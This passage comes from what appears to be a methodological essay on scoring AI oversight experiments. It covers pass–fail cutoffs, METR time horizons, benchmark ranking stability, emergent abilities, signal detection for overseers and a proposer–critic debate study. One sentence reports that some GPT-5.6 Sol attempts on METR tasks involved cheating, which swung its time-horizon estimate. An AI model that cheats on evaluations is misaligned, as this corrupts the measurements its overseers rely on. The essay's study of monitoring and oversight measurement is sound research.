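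One possible reason is that a model asked only whether a passage is relevant has to choose its own cutoff, so it might well pass one that it would have graded 1, "related". The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they take their results overall as a sign that models may be better suited to coarse judgments. But the comparison favors collecting grades and applying a cutoff later, at least for small models judging short passages. It also fits the QEDBENCH finding that lenient judges stayed lenient when asked for a strict pass or fail.

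### Partial credit and METR's time horizons

Suppose one AI agent half-finishes every task, while another finishes half the tasks and makes no progress on the rest. If half-finished work earns half marks, both average 0.5, even though only the second agent is useful to someone who needs finished work.

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, deals with the problem by using pass–fail verdicts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. They timed people on software and research tasks, ran each AI agent about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve to the results:

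*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The number β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

Most of the tasks are naturally pass–fail. Others produce a score, such as how far the agent reduced a model's error, and METR converts those scores to verdicts with a separate cutoff for each task. The cutoff represents human performance, and METR sets it differently in its two main collections of long tasks:

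- In HCAST, a varied set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, the human testers worked towards a target score. METR uses the same target as the agent's cutoff, and it also counts only the people who reached the target when it works out how long the task takes.
- In RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems, the human testers had no target. They had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR gives each task a length of eight hours and sets the cutoff at the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours.

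The cutoff helps define the measurement. A task counts as eight hours long because a person needs eight hours to reach a certain standard. An agent that gets halfway to that standard may have done only the easy part, which might have taken the person one hour.

Kwa and colleagues also tried the calculation without cutoffs, using each agent's average score in place of its success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their main analysis, then had a time horizon of nearly two hours, compared with 59 minutes under the pass–fail rule. METR (2026) re-estimated the pass–fail figure on a larger set of tasks and got 60 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes, which excludes two hours. The test without cutoffs used a slightly different version of the analysis, so the comparison is inexact.

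They distrust the higher figure because, on most tasks, averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance half the time. They also think that scoring without cutoffs exaggerates how fast AI is improving, since longer tasks are more likely to have continuous scores. But they concede that scoring without cutoffs captures more signal from the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. At the time, most models fell below the human standard on those tasks, so the cutoff usually reduced their partial progress to a score of zero. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus passed 0% of attempts, o1-preview 2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4% and o1 7%. These pass rates don't show which models were close to the human level and which had barely started.

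That loss became visible when METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, on tasks whose descriptions are public. On one RE-Bench task the success rate went from 0% to 100%, and on three others it went from 25% or 50% to at least 86%. Leaving out all the public tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR suspects this drop shows how much a few tasks can move the estimate. The cutoff makes the jumps in success rate harder to interpret, because a model that started just short of the human standard and improved slightly would show the same jump as one that started far below it. The underlying scores would distinguish the two cases.

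*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original result on related grounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but on none of those that take two to four hours. The failures on the longer tasks lowered the fitted estimate to 59 minutes. The essay argues against drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 samples.

METR's objection to partial credit is good, but it applies to treating an average score of 0.5 as a 50% chance of success. An analyst could instead keep the scores and find the task length at which the agent's average falls below the average person's. This would credit partial progress without lowering the standard.

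Suppose that in an oversight experiment, a critic's notes help non-experts raise their specifications from an average grade of 2 to an average of 3, and a specification is usable only from 4 upwards. The higher average looks like a success, although the number of usable specifications may hardly have changed. But reporting only the share that pass would hide the improvement, which a researcher developing the protocol would want to know about long before the specifications became usable.

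### Results that people can understand

People who would learn nothing from an average score on a set of research tasks can understand a time horizon, such as the statement that an AI completes half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. One of the measure's developers defends it as intuitive even while listing its limitations, and adds that METR kept to a simple curve partly to make its methods easy to understand (METR (2026)).

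Verdicts also make different tasks comparable. The scores in RE-Bench include the logarithm of a running time, a measure of a language model's prediction error, and the percentage of contests that a chatbot wins. Averaging these makes no sense. Once each task has a cutoff at human performance, a pass means the same thing on all of them. The experimenter could instead rescale each score, but that takes two reference points per task, one for zero and one for full marks, while a verdict needs only one.

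Researchers in other fields have defended cutoffs on similar grounds. Farrington and Loeber (2000), in *Some Benefits of Dichotomization in Psychiatric and Criminological Research*, used data on delinquency among boys in Pittsburgh. Their conclusions about the most important risk factors changed little when they split the variables in two, or when they moved the point of the split. Splitting the variables also let them describe their findings in terms of risk, which a wide audience understands. Lewis's *In Defence of the Dichotomy* (2004) defends cutoffs in drug trials, where a doctor may find the proportion of patients who improved easier to use than an average change on a symptom scale.

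This argument strongly supports presenting results as pass–fail verdicts but only weakly supports analyzing them that way. An experimenter can compare protocols using the grades and then tell readers how many outputs passed under each. Readers can also misunderstand a simple number. The METR developer wrote the list of limitations because people kept misreading the time horizon, for instance as the length of time an AI can work on its own, or as a sign that any shorter task can safely be delegated.

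A pass rate can also depend on decisions that the number doesn't show. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure, if they counted as successes. Grades wouldn't have settled how to treat cheating either, but a reader who sees only the time horizon can't tell that someone had to decide.

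### When the quality really comes in two kinds

Streiner's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2002) warns psychiatric researchers against cutoffs but allows them when a variable is highly skewed or its relation to another variable is nonlinear. In oversight, scores might be skewed because most outputs earn the top grade, or the relation might be nonlinear because quality makes no difference to the user until it is high enough for a program to run.

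Consumer psychologists had a fiercer dispute over median splits in 2015. Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues argued in *Toward a More Nuanced Understanding of the Statistical Properties of a Median Split* that researchers may split a predictor at its median if it is uncorrelated with their other predictors, since the split then weakens effects but doesn't create false ones. Oversight experimenters can often meet this condition for their main comparison by assigning outputs to protocols at random, so that an output's quality has no systematic connection with its protocol.

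The condition fails if the experimenter adds a variable such as output length to the analysis and longer outputs tend to be better. Within the "acceptable" class, longer outputs will still be better on average, so an overseer who responds only to quality will seem to favor length.

McClelland, Lynch and colleagues replied in *Median Splits, Type II Errors, and False-Positive Consumer Psychology* (2015) that weakening effects is harmful in itself. When studies have little power to detect real effects, false alarms make up a larger share of their significant results.

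In *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009) looked for good reasons to dichotomize. They asked 66 researchers who had published work with split variables why they split them, and asked 53 authors from a leading methods journal when a split might work better. They then tested many of the answers in simulations. Unsplit measures performed better in most situations and never substantially worse. Apart from studies of extreme groups and of how a cutoff will perform in practical use, they accept a split only if the thing measured really has two categories, the measure is highly reliable, and the split produces groups of about the right sizes.

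A small example shows why they need all three conditions. Suppose half of an AI's proofs are sound and half are flawed, and a protocol raises the sound share to 60%. Sound proofs receive grades around 4 and flawed ones around 2, with a standard deviation of half a point within each group. If we ignore rounding, a cutoff at 3 classifies about 98% of the proofs correctly. By the same calculation as before, the verdicts are about 14% more efficient than the averages, because the cutoff removes grading noise while still separating sound proofs from flawed ones.

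If the graders are less reliable and the standard deviation is a full point, the verdicts are about 7% less efficient than the averages. If the graders are reliable but the experimenter puts the cutoff at 4, it falls in the middle of the sound proofs' scores instead of between the two categories. Half the sound proofs then fail, and the verdicts are only 39% as efficient as the averages.

In some AI evaluations, agents tend to either always pass or always fail a given task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, with six attempts at each, it would have always succeeded or always failed on only about 3% of them. But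 this pattern is in success rates across tasks, after each attempt had been scored as a pass or a fail, so it doesn't show that the quality of the work itself comes in two kinds. An agent that always fails a task could be just short of the cutoff every time.

Experimenters who believe there is a real line between passing and failing work can build it into the grading scale. In a small side study, Kwa and colleagues asked software maintainers to score proposed code changes from METR's own projects. A change scored 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor corrections before the maintainers could accept it, 0.75 if they could accept it despite small flaws, and 1 if they could accept it as it was. These scores convert directly into pass–fail verdicts because the graders knew as they scored that the line between 0.25 and 0.75 separated changes they could accept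 from those they could not yet accept.

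## Whether moving the cutoff changes the conclusion

The maintainers in that study knew what the line between 0.25 and 0.75 meant when they scored. In most graded work, the experimenter sets the cutoff after scoring, and a colleague might have set it a point higher. Raising the cutoff can only lower the share of passes or leave it unchanged. It can also change which of two protocols looks better, and whether progress over several generations of AI models looks steady or sudden.

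Moving the cutoff can change the pass rate a lot. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) tests AI agents that write front-end code, and an agent completes a task by meeting a large enough fraction of the task's criteria. Raising that fraction from 0.75 to 0.80 and then to 0.90 lowered the average pass rate of five models from 58% to 51% to 45%, and widened the gap between the best and worst model from 18 points to 21. The lists of criteria are short, so a cutoff of 0.80 already requires every criterion for 87% of the core tasks, and raising it to 0.90 changes the rule for only about one task in eight.

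Dropping the cutoff altogether can have a larger effect. When METR did this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon nearly doubled. A reader who knows the cutoff can allow for this. But researchers run oversight experiments mainly to find out which protocol is better, so a ranking that depends on the cutoff would be a more serious problem.

### How two protocols trade places

Suppose experts grade the specifications that non-experts produce under two protocols. Under protocol A the grades are normally distributed with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under protocol B the mean is 3.6 and the standard deviation is 1.0. With a cutoff of 3, A passes 84% of its outputs and B passes 73%. With a cutoff of 4, A passes 16% and B passes 34%.

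B's work is slightly better on average but much more uneven, so B passes less often than A at a low cutoff and more often at a high one. Both results are correct. A is the better choice for someone who would be harmed by any specification below 3, and B is the better choice for someone who can only use a specification of 4 or more.

The two protocols have the same pass share at a cutoff of 3.4. In general, two normal curves with means μ and standard deviations σ have equal pass shares at

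*c* = (μ_A σ_B − μ_B σ_A) / (σ_B − σ_A),

so two protocols with different spreads always trade places at exactly one cutoff. Whether this matters depends on whether that cutoff is one that somebody might sensibly choose. If the spreads are equal, the curves never cross and the protocol with the higher mean wins at every cutoff.

Real grades needn't follow normal curves. Whatever their distribution, no cutoff can reverse the ranking of two protocols if one's pass share is at least as high as the other's at every cutoff. Statisticians call this condition stochastic dominance. On a scale from 1 to 5, checking it takes four comparisons, at cutoffs of 2, 3, 4 and 5, because every grade passes at 1.

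The averages must then agree too, because the average grade on that scale equals 1 plus the sum of the four pass shares. The ten outputs in the earlier example had expert pass shares of 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%, which add up to 2.3, and their average grade was 3.3. The average therefore gives every cutoff equal weight, while a pass share reflects only one.

Adding up an overseer's wrong verdicts across the cutoffs likewise gives their total error in points. In that example, the overseer's score was one point off the expert's on seven outputs. Applying the same cutoff to both sets of scores gives two wrong verdicts at a cutoff of 2, one at 3, two at 4 and two at 5, for a total of seven. So if one protocol leads to fewer wrong verdicts than another at every cutoff, its overseers must also be closer to the experts on average.

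In a real comparison of two treatments, one had the higher average score and the other had the higher pass rate. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested how well AI models continue a task that another model has begun. The new model received either the end of the earlier transcript or organized notes of the same length. Each of the 739 tasks had between 8 and 17 yes-or-no criteria. For the model Kimi K2, switching from the transcript to the notes lowered the average share of criteria met from 82.8% to 79.5%, but raised the share of tasks on which it met every criterion from 27.5% to 36.5%, a gain of 67 tasks.

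When a pass requires meeting every criterion, the result is sensitive to which criteria are on the list. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with an extra criterion for whether the model had reported an order's status correctly. Under the original list, the notes raised the pass rate of all six models by 7 to 12 points. With the extra criterion, the notes lowered it for five of the six, and Claude's gain of 9 points became a loss of 10. Four of those five losses have confidence intervals that include zero, so it is fairer to conclude that the notes stopped helping these models than that they harmed them. Adding an eleventh criterion to a task with ten can lower the average-based score by at most nine points, but it can turn a pass into a fail.

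### EverydayBench at five cutoffs

The most detailed recent evidence on rankings comes from *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on ordinary digital work, such as comparing products or planning trips. It has 77 tasks, each with about four components. A language model scores each component from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5. The overall score is the weighted average divided by five. An agent passes a task if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 on every component.

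This rule is strict, since work that earns a 4 on every component scores 80% and fails. With an overall cutoff that high, the minimum for each component hardly matters. Removing it would raise the pass rate over all runs only from 31.7% to 32.1%.

Huang and colleagues recalculated the results at five cutoffs for the 19 agents (models together with the software that runs them) on their main leaderboard, keeping the component minimum at 3. They used a rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

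| Cutoff | Runs that pass | Correlation with ranking at 85% | Correlation with ranking by average score | GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | GPT-6 Sol, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 71.4% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 55.8% | 58.4% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 1 | 0.90 | 28.6% | 39.0% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 15.6% | 19.5% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 7.8% | 6.5% |

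The pass rate falls by a factor of seven from the top of the table to the bottom, but the ranking barely changes until the cutoff reaches 95%, where two agents pass no tasks. No other agent passes more tasks than both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at any of the five cutoffs.

The ranking by average score agrees less well with the rankings by pass rate. GPT-6 Sol running in Qwen Code came seventeenth of 19 by average score and eighth by pass rate. Eight other agents passed fewer tasks than it did at all five cutoffs, but at least six of those eight had a higher average. Its low average must come from tasks on which it scored well below 75%, probably because its output was missing or in the wrong format, which scores zero. Checking five cutoffs between 75% and 95% doesn't show how low the failing scores are, so the dominance condition must hold at every cutoff.

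Moving the cutoff can also reverse the order of neighboring agents. The last two columns of the table show the same model in the same software at two settings for how long it reasons. The medium setting passes seven more tasks than the high setting at a cutoff of 75%, eight fewer at 85%, and one more at 95%.

The swap may be due to luck. Each agent attempted each task once, and one task is worth 1.3 percentage points. If we treat the runs as independent, two equally good agents would differ by as much as these two do at 85% about one time in six. The possibility of luck is also a reason not to trust a ranking between close competitors that rests on a single cutoff.

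Other benchmarks give a similar picture:

- *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, found a rank correlation of 0.965 between cutoffs of 0.50 and 0.75 across 20 models. The stricter cutoff cost one of the strongest models 7 points and one of the weaker ones 16.
- *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a task only if the agent passes it on all three attempts. Its rankings at cutoffs of 0.70 and 0.80 were close to the one at 0.75, with Kendall correlations of 0.89 and 0.93. At 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74, which means that about 13% of the pairs of agents had changed places, if there were no ties.
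- *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, moved one of its cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.95 and found that only three pairs among its 12 systems swapped. All three were pairs with similar pass rates.

Rankings are most stable when few outputs lie near the cutoff. In *Stargazer* (2026), where agents fit models to astronomical data, most submissions scored above 0.9 or below 0.5. Moving the cutoff by 10% in either direction changed overall pass rates by less than 5 points. Even so, GPT-5-mini led GPT-5.2 by 3.6 points on the medium tasks at the usual cutoff but trailed it by 1.7 points at the stricter cutoff.

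These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, at least for oversight. A leaderboard includes very weak and very strong agents, which are easy to tell apart with any reasonable cutoff. An oversight experiment compares two or three protocols, usually with the same AI and similar overseers, so the differences between them are more like the difference between medium and high effort.

### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

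Researchers also want to know whether a protocol keeps helping as the AI gets stronger, which is the "scalable" part of scalable oversight. Suppose grades are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a critic's notes always raise the average by half a point across five generations of AI, each half a point better than the one before. The last three columns show how many percentage points the notes add to the pass share.

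| Generation | Average grade without notes | Average grade with notes | Gain at cutoff 2.5 | Gain at cutoff 3.5 | Gain at cutoff 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 34 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 34 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 14 | 34 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2 | 34 | 14 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 34 |

The benefit of the notes never changes, but they change the pass share only when they move grades across the cutoff. An experimenter with the lowest cutoff would therefore report that the notes stop working as AI improves, while one with the highest cutoff would report that they are useless at first and then increasingly valuable. Education researchers have found the same problem with the share of pupils that US schools rate "proficient", where trends and gaps between groups can change in size and even in sign when the passing score changes.

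The pass share also makes steady progress look abrupt. At a cutoff of 3.5, outputs without notes pass 0%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84% of the time over the five generations, although the average grade rises by the same half point each time. *EVA-Bench* also expects to raise its default cutoff as voice agents get faster, so later pass rates won't be comparable with earlier ones unless somebody recalculates them.

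The best-known dispute about such jumps concerned "emergent abilities", which small language models seem to lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Wei and colleagues listed 137 of them in 2022. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

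In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps were a "mirage" produced by how researchers scored the answers. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a four-digit answer right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 6% to 24% to 66%. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers with a measure that gives partial credit, and reported smooth, predictable improvement.

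Berti and colleagues doubt that the smoother measure tracks arithmetic skill. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. METR has a similar complaint about partial credit. Berti and colleagues also point out that some of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list jumped even under measures that give partial credit.

Later experiments have found more such jumps. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and followed their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The turning point remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option, a measure with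 no cutoff. The Brier score had the same turning point, but it had already been improving before then. Du and colleagues argue that this earlier improvement doesn't always reflect better performance on the task.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained small networks hundreds of times to add long numbers, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, networks that had learned the method and those that had not. The groups remained when they replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error. They saw the same split in a language model that they partly reset and retrained 80 times. A single series of models can therefore show a real jump from one group to the other, even though the probability of landing in the successful group rises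 gradually with size.

The survey by Berti and colleagues also describes a study of several thousand public models that found gradual change and no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

A sudden rise in the share of outputs that pass may mean that quality gradually rose past the cutoff, or that outputs moved from a failing group to a successful one. As with the jumps in METR's success rates, we can tell which happened only from the underlying scores.

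### Choosing the cutoff after seeing the grades

An experimenter who is free to choose the cutoff may choose the one that gives the clearest result. Cancer researchers did this for years. They measured some property of a tumor, tried every possible cutoff, and reported the one that best separated patients who did well from those who did badly. *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994) showed that this raises the false-positive rate to around 40%, instead of the nominal 5%. Keeping the rate at 5% would require a *p*-value of about 0.002 for the best cutoff.

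Every cutoff tried is another chance for random variation to look like an effect. Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher showed this in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor* with data on 109 breast-cancer patients. They randomly reassigned a tumor measurement among the patients, which destroys any real connection with survival, and then searched for the best cutoff. In 100 repetitions, they found a "significant" effect 44 times. None of the estimated effects was near the true value of zero, because the search always picks out a difference. After a correction for the search, 5 of the 100 results were significant. In the real data, the best cutoff had a *p*-value of 0.007, which became 0.123 after correction.

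The chosen cutoffs also fail to carry over to new data. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Problems Caused by Categorizing Continuous Variables* quotes a count of 19 different cutoffs in the literature on that one tumor measurement. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a 2026 study of brain tumors, deliberately picked the best cutoff in separate groups of patients to show what goes wrong. In one group, the best cutoff linked high activity of a gene to worse survival (*p* = 0.0041, or 0.094 after correction). In another, it linked high activity to better survival.

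Those researchers cut a predictor, while an oversight experimenter would usually cut the outcome, but searching for the best cutoff inflates false positives in the same way. The inflation depends on how many cutoffs the scale offers. If two protocols are really identical and the five grades are equally common, choosing the best of the four cutoffs gives a false positive about 15% of the time, which is three times the nominal 5% but well below the 40% in the cancer studies. A rubric scored out of 100 offers far more cutoffs, so its risk is closer to that 40%.

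Fixing the cutoff beforehand restores the 5% false-positive rate. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, recommends rules that don't depend on the results, such as three groups of equal size. An experimenter can look at the grades before choosing the cutoff, provided nobody knows which protocol produced which output. The experimenter can also set the cutoff on a separate pilot set. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores how well coding agents work, calculated a cutoff of 46.4 from a pilot set and kept it for all 1,815 runs in the main evaluation.

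Fixing the cutoff in advance prevents cheating and self-deception, but the conclusion can still depend on which cutoff was chosen. In the example of protocols A and B, one experimenter might register a cutoff of 3 and another a cutoff of 4. Both would have valid *p*-values but would recommend different protocols.

Reporting the results at every cutoff deals with that. A five-grade scale has four possible cutoffs, so this takes four pass rates per protocol, and readers can see whether the protocols' ranking changes. If the experimenter wants to claim significance at whichever cutoff looks best, each test needs a stricter threshold, such as 0.0125 instead of 0.05. A single test that uses the order of the grades, like the one in the head-injury trial, doesn't need this correction. It is probably best to name one cutoff in advance for the main result and publish the results at the others beside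 it.

### Evidence that oversight experiments could supply

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of agents, because oversight researchers still work mostly on questions with right answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, compares debate with a protocol in which the AI experts try to reach the truth together. It tests both on difficult reasoning questions that the strongest models sometimes get wrong.

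To test whether the cutoff changes conclusions about oversight, researchers would need to run at least two protocols on the same open-ended tasks, have experts grade every output without knowing which protocol produced it, and publish the pass shares and the overseers' errors at every cutoff. If the same protocol were usually ahead at every cutoff, the choice of cutoff would affect how good a protocol looks but not which one to use. If the order often changed between reasonable cutoffs, anyone reporting a single verdict would have to defend their cutoff. Some of this data may already exist, since McAleese and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 for several kinds of critique.

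New experiments would have to be larger than most existing ones. For protocols A and B, an 80% chance of detecting B's lead at a cutoff of 4 requires about 80 outputs per protocol, while the same chance of detecting A's lead at a cutoff of 3 requires about 195. An experiment with 77 outputs per protocol, the number of tasks in EverydayBench, would detect B's lead about three-quarters of the time and A's lead less than half the time.

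## What binary accuracy says about an overseer

Binary accuracy is the share of the overseer's verdicts that match the experts'. It depends on how well the overseer judges, how many of the outputs are acceptable, and how generous the overseer is, so two equally skilled overseers can have very different accuracies.

### How much of the work is acceptable

In the earlier example of ten outputs, only two were acceptable at a cutoff of 5, and the overseer got 8 of 10 verdicts right. Someone who failed every output without reading it would also get 8 of 10 right, so 80% accuracy here is no evidence of skill.

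Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used this comparison in an experiment with people. They chose hard questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right. A participant who always agreed with the model would score 75%, so a protocol has to beat 75% to show that the person adds anything. They found no overall advantage for the protocols they tested, although reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong.

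Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the data of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants scored higher with an AI assistant than either they or the assistant did alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that part of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. A person can outscore the assistant this way without being able to tell when it is wrong.

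An experimenter can fix the pass share by showing outputs in pairs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed each judge one true claim and one false claim and asked which was true, so a judge who guesses scores 50%. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Hearing a single AI argue for one claim did not raise it (51% before, 49% after). Graded outputs can also be paired, as Baig and colleagues showed with research proposals. But a judge who must pick one of two can't be lenient, so pairs don't show how an overseer would treat outputs that arrive one at a time.

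### How readily the overseer passes work

Suppose 80% of outputs are acceptable. The overseer's scores follow a normal curve with mean 1 for acceptable outputs and another with mean 0 for unacceptable ones, both with standard deviation 1. The overseer passes every output that scores above a cutoff.

| Overseer's cutoff | Accuracy | Unacceptable outputs passed | Acceptable outputs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
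| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| 0 | 77% | 50% | 16% |
| −0.89 | 81% | 81% | 3% |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0 raises accuracy by 8 points, although the overseer is no better at telling acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Four out of five outputs are acceptable, so passing more outputs corrects more errors than it causes, and passing all of them would give 80% accuracy. This overseer's accuracy is highest at a cutoff of −0.89, which passes most of the unacceptable outputs.

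A judge's leniency can change for reasons unrelated to the work being judged. *Context Over Content* (2026) found that three AI judges became more lenient when prompts mentioned what was at stake, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average and by 9.8 at most. If two protocols word their instructions differently, a difference of that size in their accuracy may come from the wording rather than from how well the overseers judge.

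Leniency is also a poor predictor of skill. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) compared 16 AI models that rate how physically plausible videos are. The stricter and more lenient halves agreed with human ratings about equally well on average, and agreement varied widely within each half. Leniency and skill were not entirely unrelated, though, because the lenient judges left a larger gap between their scores for the worst and best videos.

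### Signal detection

Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals have a standard way of separating discrimination from leniency, called signal detection theory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for human oversight. Let *H* be the share of acceptable outputs that the overseer passes and *F* the share of unacceptable outputs that the overseer passes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

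*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½(z(*H*) + z(*F*))

Here z turns a share into a point on the normal curve, as in the earlier calculation of efficiency. *d*′ measures discrimination, and *c* measures how much the overseer leans towards failing work, so a negative *c* means leniency. In the example, *d*′ is 1 at both cutoffs, while *c* is 0 at a cutoff of 0.5 and −0.5 at a cutoff of 0. The formulas therefore correctly show the whole change as a change in leniency.

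*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to AI overseers that read a record of the steps behind a recommendation. A long, convincing record might lower *d*′ by making errors harder to catch, or it might shift *c* by giving the overseer more to doubt, so that it rejects more sound work. Accuracy could fall in either case, but moving the overseer's cutoff could correct only the shift in *c*, not the drop in *d*′.

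The formulas assume that the scores of acceptable and unacceptable outputs are equally spread out. If the acceptable outputs in the example had a standard deviation of 2, lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0 would reduce *d*′ from 0.75 to 0.5, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the overseer had become less discriminating. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a version of *d*′ for unequal spreads, which requires the ratio of the two spreads. That ratio can't be estimated from a single pair of error rates, but it can be estimated from ratings on a scale, because each step on the scale serves as another cutoff.

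### From correlation to accuracy

The correlation *r* between the overseer's scores and the experts' grades also determines accuracy in a simple case. If both are normally distributed and the experimenter cuts each at its median, accuracy is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The outputs can be pictured as a round cloud of points on a flat surface. The expert grade is a point's position along one direction, the overseer's score is its position along another, and the correlation *r* is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The verdicts differ when a point is ahead of the center along one direction and behind it along the other. Because the cloud is round, the chance of that is the angle divided by 180 degrees. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so the verdicts differ about 20% of the time.

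When half the outputs are acceptable, correlations of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 between the overseer's scores and the experts' give accuracies of 70%, 80% and 86%. An accuracy of 90% requires a correlation of 0.95. Even an overseer who is right only 80% of the time therefore gives scores that follow the experts' closely.

The formula holds only when half the outputs pass. In the next table, the correlation stays at 0.8 and both cutoffs move down together, so the overseer always passes the same share of outputs as the experts do.

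| Pass share | Accuracy | Accuracy of passing everything | Unacceptable outputs passed | Acceptable outputs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% | 30% | 13% |
| 90% | 91% | 90% | 44% | 5% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 3% |

The overseer's scores follow the experts' equally closely in every row. The same pattern would appear if the cutoff stayed fixed and the AI improved until 95% of its work was acceptable. An experimenter who tracked accuracy would report that oversight was improving, even though the overseer was letting through a growing share of the unacceptable work.

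### The proposer–critic debate study

Elasky and colleagues designed their debate study, published in May 2026, with this problem in mind. A model called the proposer solves a problem, and the same model, in the role of critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution. The proposer and critic argue their positions for two rounds, and then a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is consultancy, which has no critic. No model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, a requirement that would have handicapped consultancy.

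The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks, checked by hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles with exact solutions. The researchers ran five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives both labels equal weight. The share of correct solutions varied between settings, and consultancy made judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, so a judge could have raised its accuracy by defaulting to one verdict.

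The table compares consultancy (first figure) with debate (second figure). False acceptances and false rejections are shares of all verdicts.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Tasks | Macro-F1 gain (points) | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 81% → 92% | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 70% → 81% | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
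| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 80% → 88% | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 83% | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 76% → 78% | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

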